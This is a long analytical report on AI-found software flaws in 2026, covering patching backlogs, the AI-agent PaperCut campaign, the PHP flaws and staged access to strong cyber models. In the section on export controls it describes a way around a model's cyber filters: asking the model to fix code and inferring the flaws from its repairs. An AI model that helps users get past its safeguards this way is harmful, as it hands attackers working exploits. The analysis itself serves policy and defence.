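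Garrity adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 credited CVEs, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS, and concludes that the findings are not very dangerous. The low rate of exploitation does not show this, because it would also result from successful coordinated disclosure, which aims to get flaws patched before attackers learn of them. The rate, 0.45%, is not far from the roughly 1% that VulnCheck found for all flaws catalogued in 2025, and for recent flaws it will probably rise as more exploitation is confirmed.

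Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the models, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which it advertises at the end of its posts. Their raw figures nearly match, however, once each is labeled correctly. The ledger's 4,866 reported and 217 fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total.

### Owners who fix their own code

Organisations that control their own code fix flaws much faster than volunteers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week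 for the open-source reports.

The 700 and the 23 are not directly comparable. Anthropic did not say how many companies were involved or how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and some may have been trivial. The tool ran on a weaker, publicly available model. Companies also choose what to scan and when, so they get the findings when someone is free to deal with them.

Being open source doesn't explain the gap either, since Firefox is open source too. Mozilla pays engineers to maintain the code and decides when to release new versions.

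Checking reports carefully before sending them may also help. KIberblick, whose comparison of the two counts appears above, runs a small AI scanning service. It has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, each with a reproducible demonstration, and says the projects have fixed 80%. That is eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5. The sample is small and the 80% figure is self-reported, but the result suggests that maintainers can fix most of the reports they receive when each one is easy to confirm.

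The reports are also spread unevenly across projects, which an average does not show. Of the 95 CVEs that Anthropic's dashboard listed in November, 37 were in three projects: wolfSSL, the office suite LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP.

A finished patch still has to reach users, in companies as much as in open source. When Anthropic announced a wider programme of help for defenders in October, it conceded that Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic (2026) emphasised how much harder it is to verify a flaw than to find one.

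### A hundred and fifty person-years

The amount of labour behind all this is surprisingly small. Applying the 62.4% from the checked sample to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, Anthropic estimated in May that its scans had turned up nearly 3,900 flaws that really were that serious. It also said that such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If one person worked on each flaw for the whole two weeks:

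3,900 flaws × 2 weeks = 7,800 weeks ≈ 150 person-years

ISC2 estimated the world's security workforce at 5.5 million people. If they split 7,800 working weeks equally, each person would work about three and a half minutes.

Anthropic's figure of two weeks per patch probably covers the whole time between a report and its patch, and much of that is waiting rather than work. The curl flaw that Zeisberg reported took four weeks to reach a release, but nobody spent four weeks working on it. At the ten hours per report assumed for the imaginary curl team, 3,900 flaws would need about 19 person-years of work, compared with 450 if three people worked full time on each patch for two weeks.

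The average time to patch is also likely to rise. The May figure included only flaws that already had a patch, and the ones that are quick to fix get patched first. The other 455 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then were still open, and the longer they stayed open, the higher the eventual average would be.

The comparison with 5.5 million fails because almost none of those people could do this work, any more than the bank's network analyst could approve wolfSSL's fix. The work would look tiny beside that number even if it were a hundred times larger. Suppose that each of the 680 projects with reports from Anthropic has three people who can do it, or 2,040 in all. The 7,800 weeks then come to nearly four weeks of full-time work each. Volunteers who can spare ten hours a week would need about 15 weeks, during which they could do nothing else for the project, and the models are still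 finding more flaws.

Doubling the world's security workforce to 11 million would not reduce the workload of those 2,040 people. Adding one trusted maintainer to a project that has two would raise its capacity by half. Outsiders can shorten the work by writing a test or a candidate patch, which Anthropic says it tries to include with its reports, but someone inside the project still has to accept it. If most of the two weeks is spent waiting for a tester or the next scheduled release, an extra maintainer would not speed things up much.

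### Everything else in the queue

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, about 300 a day, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Only 442 of the 2026 CVEs (0.5%) credit Anthropic. Other people searching with AI probably account for some of the increase, but nobody has measured how much. The total also grows when more organisations start assigning CVE numbers to flaws in their own products.

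This stream matters more than Glasswing to the staff who install patches. Much of their software sorts patches by severity scores and lists of affected products, which the US standards agency NIST adds to CVE entries in its National Vulnerability Database. In February 2024, when new flaws were arriving at less than half the 2026 rate, NIST fell badly behind and left thousands of entries without scores. When an entry lacks a score and a product list, each organisation has to work out for itself whether the flaw affects it.

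Before the good reports came, maintainers were receiving worthless ones. Reporters pasted in chatbot output, which often described flaws that did not exist. Arapov called the AI reports of early 2025 "appalling". curl had a bug bounty that paid for each confirmed vulnerability, but Stenberg ended it at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched claims.

Closing a bounty programme deters people who are only after the money. It has much less effect on companies that scan software for research or publicity, and none on accurate reports, which still need an answer. According to KIberblick, curl's next step was to accept reports of low and medium severity only as public issues from 26 October, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. Anyone can read these issues and help to fix them, and the security team now handles privately only the few flaws that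 need secrecy. The drawbacks are that attackers can read about minor flaws before a patch exists, and that a reporter who underrates a serious flaw will make it public.

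## Attacks observed in 2026 and the workload they created

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports from VulnCheck's data that attackers began exploiting about 10% more software flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. Neither figure measures defenders' work well, because one flaw can let intruders into hundreds of organisations within two days.

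### How many flaws attackers use, and how soon

VulnCheck lists 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 were months or years old and attackers will exploit some of this year's flaws only later.

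The total also depends on who is counting. For the same six months, the security firm Flashpoint listed 239 exploited flaws and CISA only 82, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). VulnCheck has the longest list because it compiles reports from many organisations, 79 of which were the first to report at least one flaw. It also runs deliberately vulnerable machines to detect attacks. These detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed.

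The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges several such lists, counted 57,883 published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Its operators refuse to calculate the share of flaws exploited, because more organisations now assign CVE numbers, which has inflated the count of published flaws. The same objection applies to VulnCheck's falling ratio. If VulnCheck's count of 93,450 CVEs by 9 November is comparable, publication rose from about 240 a day before September to about 500 a day afterwards.

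Three firms measure how quickly attackers start using a flaw, and their answers look contradictory:

| Firm | Flaws counted | Time from publication to first known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495, first half of 2026 | 23% on or before the day of publication; median 80 days |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| Rapid7 | 43 of high or critical severity, third quarter of 2026 | Average three days; 71% within a week |

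VulnCheck includes flaws of any age, so a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used this year pulls the median up. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) draws on free security software that runs on about 500,000 working servers and reports the first attack the software recognises. The software can recognise an attack only if somebody has written a detection rule for the flaw. The Rapid7 figures, summarised in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), cover a single quarter and only serious flaws, so they probably favour quick cases. The last two rows are the useful ones for someone deciding which patch to install tonight. When attackers take up a serious new flaw, they often do so within a week.

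VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, similar to 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), so any speeding-up must have come after the first month, when defenders have had more time to react.

### Whether AI is behind the change

Nobody can yet tell how much of these changes comes from AI and how much from better detection. VulnCheck added CrowdSec as a source only in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 CrowdSec was the first to report 64 exploited flaws. The total rose by about 45 from the previous six months. Some of those 64 would have come to light anyway, but a single new set of sensors could clearly produce a rise of this size.

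AI's role in finding the flaws is easier to trace. Garrity matched 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same rate as for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1,061 also include only flaws whose finders came forward. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI doesn't claim credit, so the catalogue credits whoever notices it next.

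There is less evidence about the use of AI in the attacks themselves. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked between July and September, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence work, told Pogorelec that company boards confuse an explosion in discovery with one in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". The 8% is probably a minimum, since investigators can rarely tell from a victim's logs whether a person or a model typed the commands. An international review of AI safety by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that attackers use AI, but it relied mainly on analyses by AI companies, which see only the misuse of their own models. Investigators got a fuller view of the two campaigns described below because they recovered the attackers' files or watched their servers.

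### How long organisations take to patch

In 2025, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists those that attackers are known to use. According to CyberScoop, the organisations had fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. If attackers start using a flaw within a week, an organisation that takes the median time to fix it is exposed for about five weeks.

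AI-assisted discovery did not cause this, because Verizon's data predate the surge, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The volume of work is a better explanation. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, but the instances they faced grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. The share they fixed therefore fell from about 17% to 12%. Some of the growth may come from scanners covering more machines, in which case the earlier figures understated the problem.

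This is the queue described by the mathematical models. Flaws were already arriving faster than organisations fixed them a year before AI multiplied the number arriving. CISA now advises organisations to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Most would have to change how they test and schedule patches to do so, because the median time to fix was 43 days even for flaws already on a list of urgent ones.

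### PaperCut, August and September 2026

PaperCut sells software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, the company published a security advisory. At 14:45 UTC on 31 August, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the advisory along with the old and new versions of the program. At 18:39, just under four hours later, the attacker broke into a first real victim, an organisation in Australia, and by 21:00 had full control of its network.

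The timeline comes from GreyNoise (2026), which runs decoy sensors across the internet and had been tracking the attacker's server since early July. On the morning of 1 September, the attacker set hundreds of AI agents to work through a list of targets. The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had broken into at least 440 systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations that owned them. Schools, universities and other education bodies owned 204 of the systems, which GreyNoise thinks reflects PaperCut's customer base rather than a special interest in education.

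Most of these break-ins went no further than the first machine or some stolen passwords. The agents stole credentials from 280 systems, but the attacker took full control of a network at only 12 organisations. When the attacker pressed on, gaining full control took between five minutes and two and a half hours. GreyNoise attributes the delays between break-in and full control to the attacker not following up. It also credits ordinary security measures, and saw one target's web firewall defeat the agents. Both explanations fit a campaign in which the agents broke into systems faster than one attacker could decide what to do next.

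Blackpoint Cyber, a second firm that investigated the campaign, reached a similar view of AI's contribution. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, found nothing new in the method of attack and concluded that the agents' strongest effect was to save human effort. Murphy and Stone had predicted this effect for organisations too small to be worth a skilled attacker's time, a description that closely fits a secondary school with an old print server.

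The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but they mistakenly broke into 20 systems in eight of those countries. This apparently did the attacker little harm.

If each of the 395 organisations had needed one investigator for one week, a modest assumption, the two-day campaign would have created about seven and a half person-years of work. GreyNoise and several incident-response firms worked around the clock just to notify the victims. Nobody has published how many victims then investigated. Any school that took no action added nothing to the workload, even though its stolen passwords still worked.

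An organisation that installed the patch within four days of the advisory was safe from this campaign, but one that took 43 days, the median Verizon reported, was exposed to it for more than five weeks.

### PHP, October 2026

The larger alarm came seven weeks later, over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. Roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and together they could let an outsider take over a server. The security firm Wiz ranked them among the most severe in the history of software.

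*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the same of PHP's small team of maintainers. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif turned the flaws into a working attack with help from OpenAI's systems.

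The maintainers' decision in 2024 was ordinary triage, but the queueing models leave out the possibility that a flaw that is harmless today may be dangerous in two years, when attackers have better tools. A project with a long list of bugs marked "not exploitable" may have to recheck them each time AI models improve, and that work falls to the same few people who made the list.

Calif reported the problem to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the language, and months of private coordination followed. The largest web hosts received the fixes first, so they could protect as many sites as possible before attackers could study the patch. The public release came on 21 October. Governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they installed it, and banks and airlines in Japan took some of their services offline too.

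Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, days before patches were released. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That could still be true if the early attackers had stolen the details or received them through a leak, but Whittaker notes that they may equally have found the flaws themselves.

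Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Few of them seem to have worked. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attempts by 22 October. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said attackers were moving more slowly than planners had expected. But a researcher at the start-up Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

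Confirmed break-ins followed within the week. On 26 October CISA added the flaws to its catalogue and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). Few victims were publicly known by that deadline. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) lists at least six successful attacks seen by GreyNoise and 24 compromised firewalls found by the security firm Dream. The intruders had picked the 24 from about 19,000 visible on the internet and attacked them mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of the firewalls, they left themselves a way back in and did nothing else.

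The other two firewalls appeared to protect an organisation affiliated with the US government, which Dream did not name. There the intruders took account credentials, private keys and a full list of users, and Dream thought they probably still had access. It blamed a Chinese group, based on the language, tools and AI models it found. CISA declined to comment. This is the most serious known harm from the PHP flaws, and Dream is the only source for it.

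The known victims number about thirty systems at most, though the flaw is in software behind most of the web. No fuller count seems to have appeared by early December, and on 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the emergency had been real or an overreaction. More intrusions may yet come to light, since victims have little to notice when a group only installs a backdoor.

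Whittaker credits both the private coordination, which largely held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck may have mattered more, since millions of sites and servers were still unpatched on 30 October, many running outdated versions of PHP, and had not suffered a wave of break-ins. Several experts told Greig that most attacks would have to be tailored to a particular target, which takes time and skill, though somewhat less of both as AI models improve.

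Patching will go on for months because PHP runs inside devices such as firewalls as well as on web servers, and the owner of a firewall usually cannot update its PHP without the manufacturer. Some devices are too old to get an update, so their owners have to replace them. The PHP Foundation also has little spare capacity. Whittaker notes that its bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

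### What responders experienced

A patch can wait its turn, but an intrusion cannot, so for incident responders the peaks in demand matter more than the average.

By the end of October, responders were describing such a peak. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) that demand had risen by double digits in six weeks. He said investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people. The company's subcontractors were fully booked, and it was moving staff from other projects.

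The size of the teams probably matters more than the number of cases. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 cases, each needing one consultant. If cases rise by 20% and one in ten now needs a team of five, the firm needs 108 people for the simple cases and 60 for the 12 large ones, a total of 168, or 68% more than before. Bettencourt did not say how many investigations had come to need larger teams. If they all had, demand for staff would have grown at least fivefold, and no firm could have met it by moving people between projects.

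The PHP flaws cannot explain most of the rise, which began in mid-September, six weeks before Sabin's article and more than a month before the patches. Ransomware gangs had also returned from their usual summer lull, according to Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security, who was already swamped before October and called the past month "the longest year of my life". Some of the apparent surge from AI may be the usual autumn increase, to which the PHP flaws then added.

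Much of the October work was checking purported exploits that turned out not to matter. Samantha Lewis, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Armadin, said her team spent days working out which of the hundreds of purported exploits for the newly found flaws threatened customers, and that many didn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) had described the same problem in August. By then, VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, at a monthly rate about 40% higher than in 2025, and fake exploits written by AI had become common whenever a flaw made the news. The researchers most often rejected an entry because it contained no exploit code.

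Even companies with little at risk lost time. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, slept less that week although few of its products were exposed, because someone had to confirm that the rest weren't. Lewis thought the number of people needed to defend against the attacks by hand was becoming "entirely untenable", and security firms are building AI tools to take over part of the work. Bettencourt said his staff were exhausted by the caseload and afraid that those tools would replace them, which makes it harder to retain people who take years to train.

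### How far to trust the accounts

Everyone quoted about the workload sells help with it. Palo Alto Networks, GuidePoint and Armadin gain when customers believe that attacks are overwhelming, and none of them published case numbers that an outsider could check. Bettencourt's claims are still fairly credible in one respect, because a company does not usually advertise that it and its subcontractors have run out of people. The sceptics Rapid7 and VulnCheck also have products to sell. They offer to tell customers which few flaws matter, so they benefit from finding that most do not.

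Journalists also wrote about October because it was bad, so the month now called "Black October" cannot serve as a sample of 2026. Rapid7's figures for July to September avoid that problem, although they end before the PHP flaws became public. In the ten countries with the most incidents, Rapid7 counted 55 ransomware attacks on governments in the third quarter, up from 48 in the second. The United States accounted for all of the increase, going from 16 to 25, while the other countries together fell from 32 to 30. Changes of that size could easily be due to chance.

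Outside a few bad weeks, the counts show attackers using slightly more flaws than before, and using AI-found flaws no more often than others. Many organisations that prepared for disaster in October did not experience one. But a fixed number of responders had to be ready for all the attacks that organisations feared. Sabin reports that some in the industry expect the strain to last another 12 to 18 months, which is less time than it takes to train a new incident responder.

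## Giving defenders access to strong models first

AI companies can choose who uses their strongest models first, although they can't produce experienced responders any faster than governments can. Under staged access, a developer gives a capable model to selected defenders before, or instead of, the general public. For a while, those defenders can search their software for flaws with a tool that attackers lack, and their existing staff can fix what they find.

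Such a head start is worth roughly its length multiplied by the rate at which defenders finish and install patches. A patch that users have not installed by the time attackers catch up protects nobody, so the installation time comes off the length:

flaws closed in time = (length of head start − time to install) × patches finished per week

Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched an average of 23 of Anthropic's open-source findings a week. At that rate, if installing the patches takes six weeks, a 26-week head start would close 20 × 23 = 460 flaws. A 52-week head start would close 46 × 23 = 1,058, more than twice as many, because the six weeks are subtracted only once. Finding flaws faster would not raise these totals, since maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

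### The companies' programmes

Anthropic built Project Glasswing around Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release. The eleven outside partners at the launch in April were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

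Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, without naming them. They were from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the strongest cyber tools. The project had about 200 members by then, at most about 0.1% of that number.

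Anthropic has since widened access. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that block cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders, and kept a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another route, which opened in August. Companies can run Mythos 5 through Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches without prompting the model themselves. Anthropic reasoned that a malicious user can do much less with a finished patch than by steering the model in direct conversation.

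In October Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
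| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move into the top tier, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. All applicants must prove who they are. Those seeking Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation or credit for finding a published flaw.

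The access tiers differ greatly in what they allow. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, in which Anthropic's filters blocked every task at the first prompt for unverified users. The filters blocked 46 tasks under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. Under Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no filters.

OpenAI had started a similar programme earlier, in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It relied more on checking users than on holding models back. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Verified users get fewer refusals, and a smaller group can use more permissive models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted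 Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI still blocks verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems without permission.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because its filters against misuse were not good enough for them. The pause lasts until the filters improve. A six-week delay applies to training the next model, as Ortutay (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies it to the release.

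The pause lengthens vetted users' head start, but only on Anthropic's models. About ten days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved AISI's Zero Energy network in every attempt. One company's pause gives defenders little extra time if a rival sells a comparable model, unless the rival's filters stop attackers from misusing it.

### Washington's voluntary framework

The US government took up staged access on 2 June. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion, according to CyberScoop. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government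 up to 30 days' access to a qualifying model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

Those 30 days are for the government. A hospital or water company on the list of partners gets a head start that begins when they end and lasts until the general release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14.

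The order also included a clause stating that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls in this way.

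The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's filters, described in *AI #173*, a June post on the forum LessWrong. A user asks the model to fix the security flaws in some code, then works out from the repairs what the flaws were. The post argues that no filter could prevent this, because a model that can write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code.

That argument is persuasive about finding flaws. It applies equally to Claude Security, since a user could presumably copy an open-source project and scan it as their own. The argument is weaker for the rest of an attack. The October test shows that filters can block most cyber tasks for users at the Defense tier while still allowing other work. A company can therefore withhold help with breaking into a network more easily than it can withhold knowledge of where the flaws are.

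The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and that access began to return on 1 July. For 18 days the order had also kept defenders from using Mythos 5, the version meant for them. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

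OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The partners had exclusive access for about 12 days, hardly enough time to test and install one round of patches. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

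The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of pre-approval in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it let developers share them with foreign governments.

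### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a model of similar strength without effective safeguards. They could steal one or use prompts to get past the filters on a public one, but the surest route is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

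In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. The first useful check came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th, 16 weeks after Glasswing began. Woodward and Rogoyski report how it did in joint British and American government tests, in which the American models ran with their safeguards off:

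| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones, a simulated company network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Average progress through its 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Running the attacker's own code through a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine | 0 of 41 flaws | About 20 of 41 |

Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in April, so an open-weight model could sometimes match it within about four months. Kimi K3 was still far from reliable, though, and could not yet fully exploit a well-protected browser engine. How long defenders' head start lasts depends on which of these abilities an attacker needs. The head start was already running out in July against attackers breaking into a small, unmonitored office network.

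Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October and scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 30 weeks after Glasswing began (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). One score does not prove that the model matches Mythos Preview, but a lag of four to seven months fits the evidence better than a year does.

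The next table puts several lengths into the formula, using 23 patches a week and Verizon's 43-day median for installing one.

| Head start | Length | Patches finished | Finished early enough to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government window in the June order | 30 days | 99 | 0 |
| Window in the May draft | 90 days | 296 | 154 |
| Glasswing launch to Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 211 days | 693 | 552 |
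| Longest period in Anthropic's forecast | 365 days | 1,199 | 1,058 |

The first two rows are hypothetical because they assume that maintainers had the model during the government's window. The formula also treats every organisation as equally slow, although some install patches overnight. Even so, a full year at this rate would deal with less than a quarter of the 4,458 reports awaiting a patch in November. Doubling the patching rate would close roughly 2,100 flaws, almost as many as doubling a year-long head start (roughly 2,300). Defenders also have more control over the patching rate than over the length of a head start, which largely depends on rival developers.

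Defenders can get another head start each time a developer builds a stronger model. The new model may find flaws that the previous one missed, and vetted users can search for those before open-weight models catch up again. The same maintainers then receive another wave of reports before they have finished with the last.

### Removing the skill during training

A developer that publishes weights can't check users or watch what they do, so any limit has to be built into the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training, which cut its hacking score from 90.5% to 81%.

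The model's failure rate on the test therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But it kept about five-sixths of its gain over its predecessor, which was 57.5 points before the removal and 48 points after it. Much of the ability to hack probably comes from general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot did not want to remove. An attacker who fails on one target can often try another, so a drop of this size is unlikely to deter many attackers.

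The weights are also public, so someone with enough money and expertise could train the model further on the missing material, though the effort may deter novices. Removing the material still has an advantage over filters because it affects every copy of the model, including those on criminals' own machines. But it weakens the model equally for honest users, so a maintainer who wants to confirm a flaw by building an exploit also gets a slightly worse tool.

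Filters alone are not enough for open-weight models. Kimi K3, for example, attempted attacks in the government tests despite its safeguards.

### Who gets left out

Early access went mainly to large companies and suppliers of critical services. One reason for this, based on the formula, is that a head start helps most when an organisation can fix flaws quickly. Companies that own their code usually can, and their customers also benefit when updates install automatically.

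The same reasoning leaves out the organisations that need the most help. A strong model is no use to a school with an old print server if nobody there installs the patches. Putting Mythos 5 inside security products that hospitals and utilities already buy, as Anthropic began to do in August, suits these organisations better than a place in Glasswing. It still only works if they buy the product and act on what it finds.

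Open-source maintainers can also apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. But the credits pay for running a model, which doesn't help a maintainer who lacks the time to review patches.

Countries outside the United States have a more basic problem, because the US government can cut off their access within days, as it did in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A country that falls back on open-weight models has no head start, though, because attackers can download the same models.

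### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security teams get the best tools, and they also sell those tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Under its October programme, Anthropic still makes the decisions, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies.

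Letting the government choose who gets early access would not obviously be fairer. The Center for American Progress notes that, without published rules, an administration could in theory give early access to one political party and not the other. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review restrictions. Anthropic's programme publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, unlike the government's framework. An outside body that published its decisions would be better than either.

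### Stolen accounts and older models

Each new organisation with access gives attackers another place to steal it from. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of having an account stolen in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be about 87%. Anthropic requires strong login protection and short-lived keys, and keeps records of most users' activity so that it can spot abuse. Some organisations are exempt from that record-keeping, which makes misuse of their accounts harder to detect.

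A stolen account does much less damage than published weights, because the company can close the account and the thief is still subject to its tier's filters. The Defense Access filters blocked 46 of the 50 test tasks, so a stolen account from one of the two upper tiers would matter most. That is a good reason for the limits of 75 and 25 users, even though they frustrate large security teams.

A more difficult objection is that attackers don't need the newest models for much of what they do. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. The PaperCut attacker started from a public advisory and a finished patch.

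Staged access helps with unreported flaws but does little about published ones. If users install patches slowly, a head start in which defenders find many flaws can leave those users exposed to more published flaws than before. The argument for staged access is strongest for software that updates itself, as browsers and phones usually do.

### Delays for honest defenders

Restrictions also affect people doing legitimate work. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately cautious when it launched Fable 5, which meant some legitimate security tasks would be diverted to other models. Even approved users may get refusals for work their tier allows.

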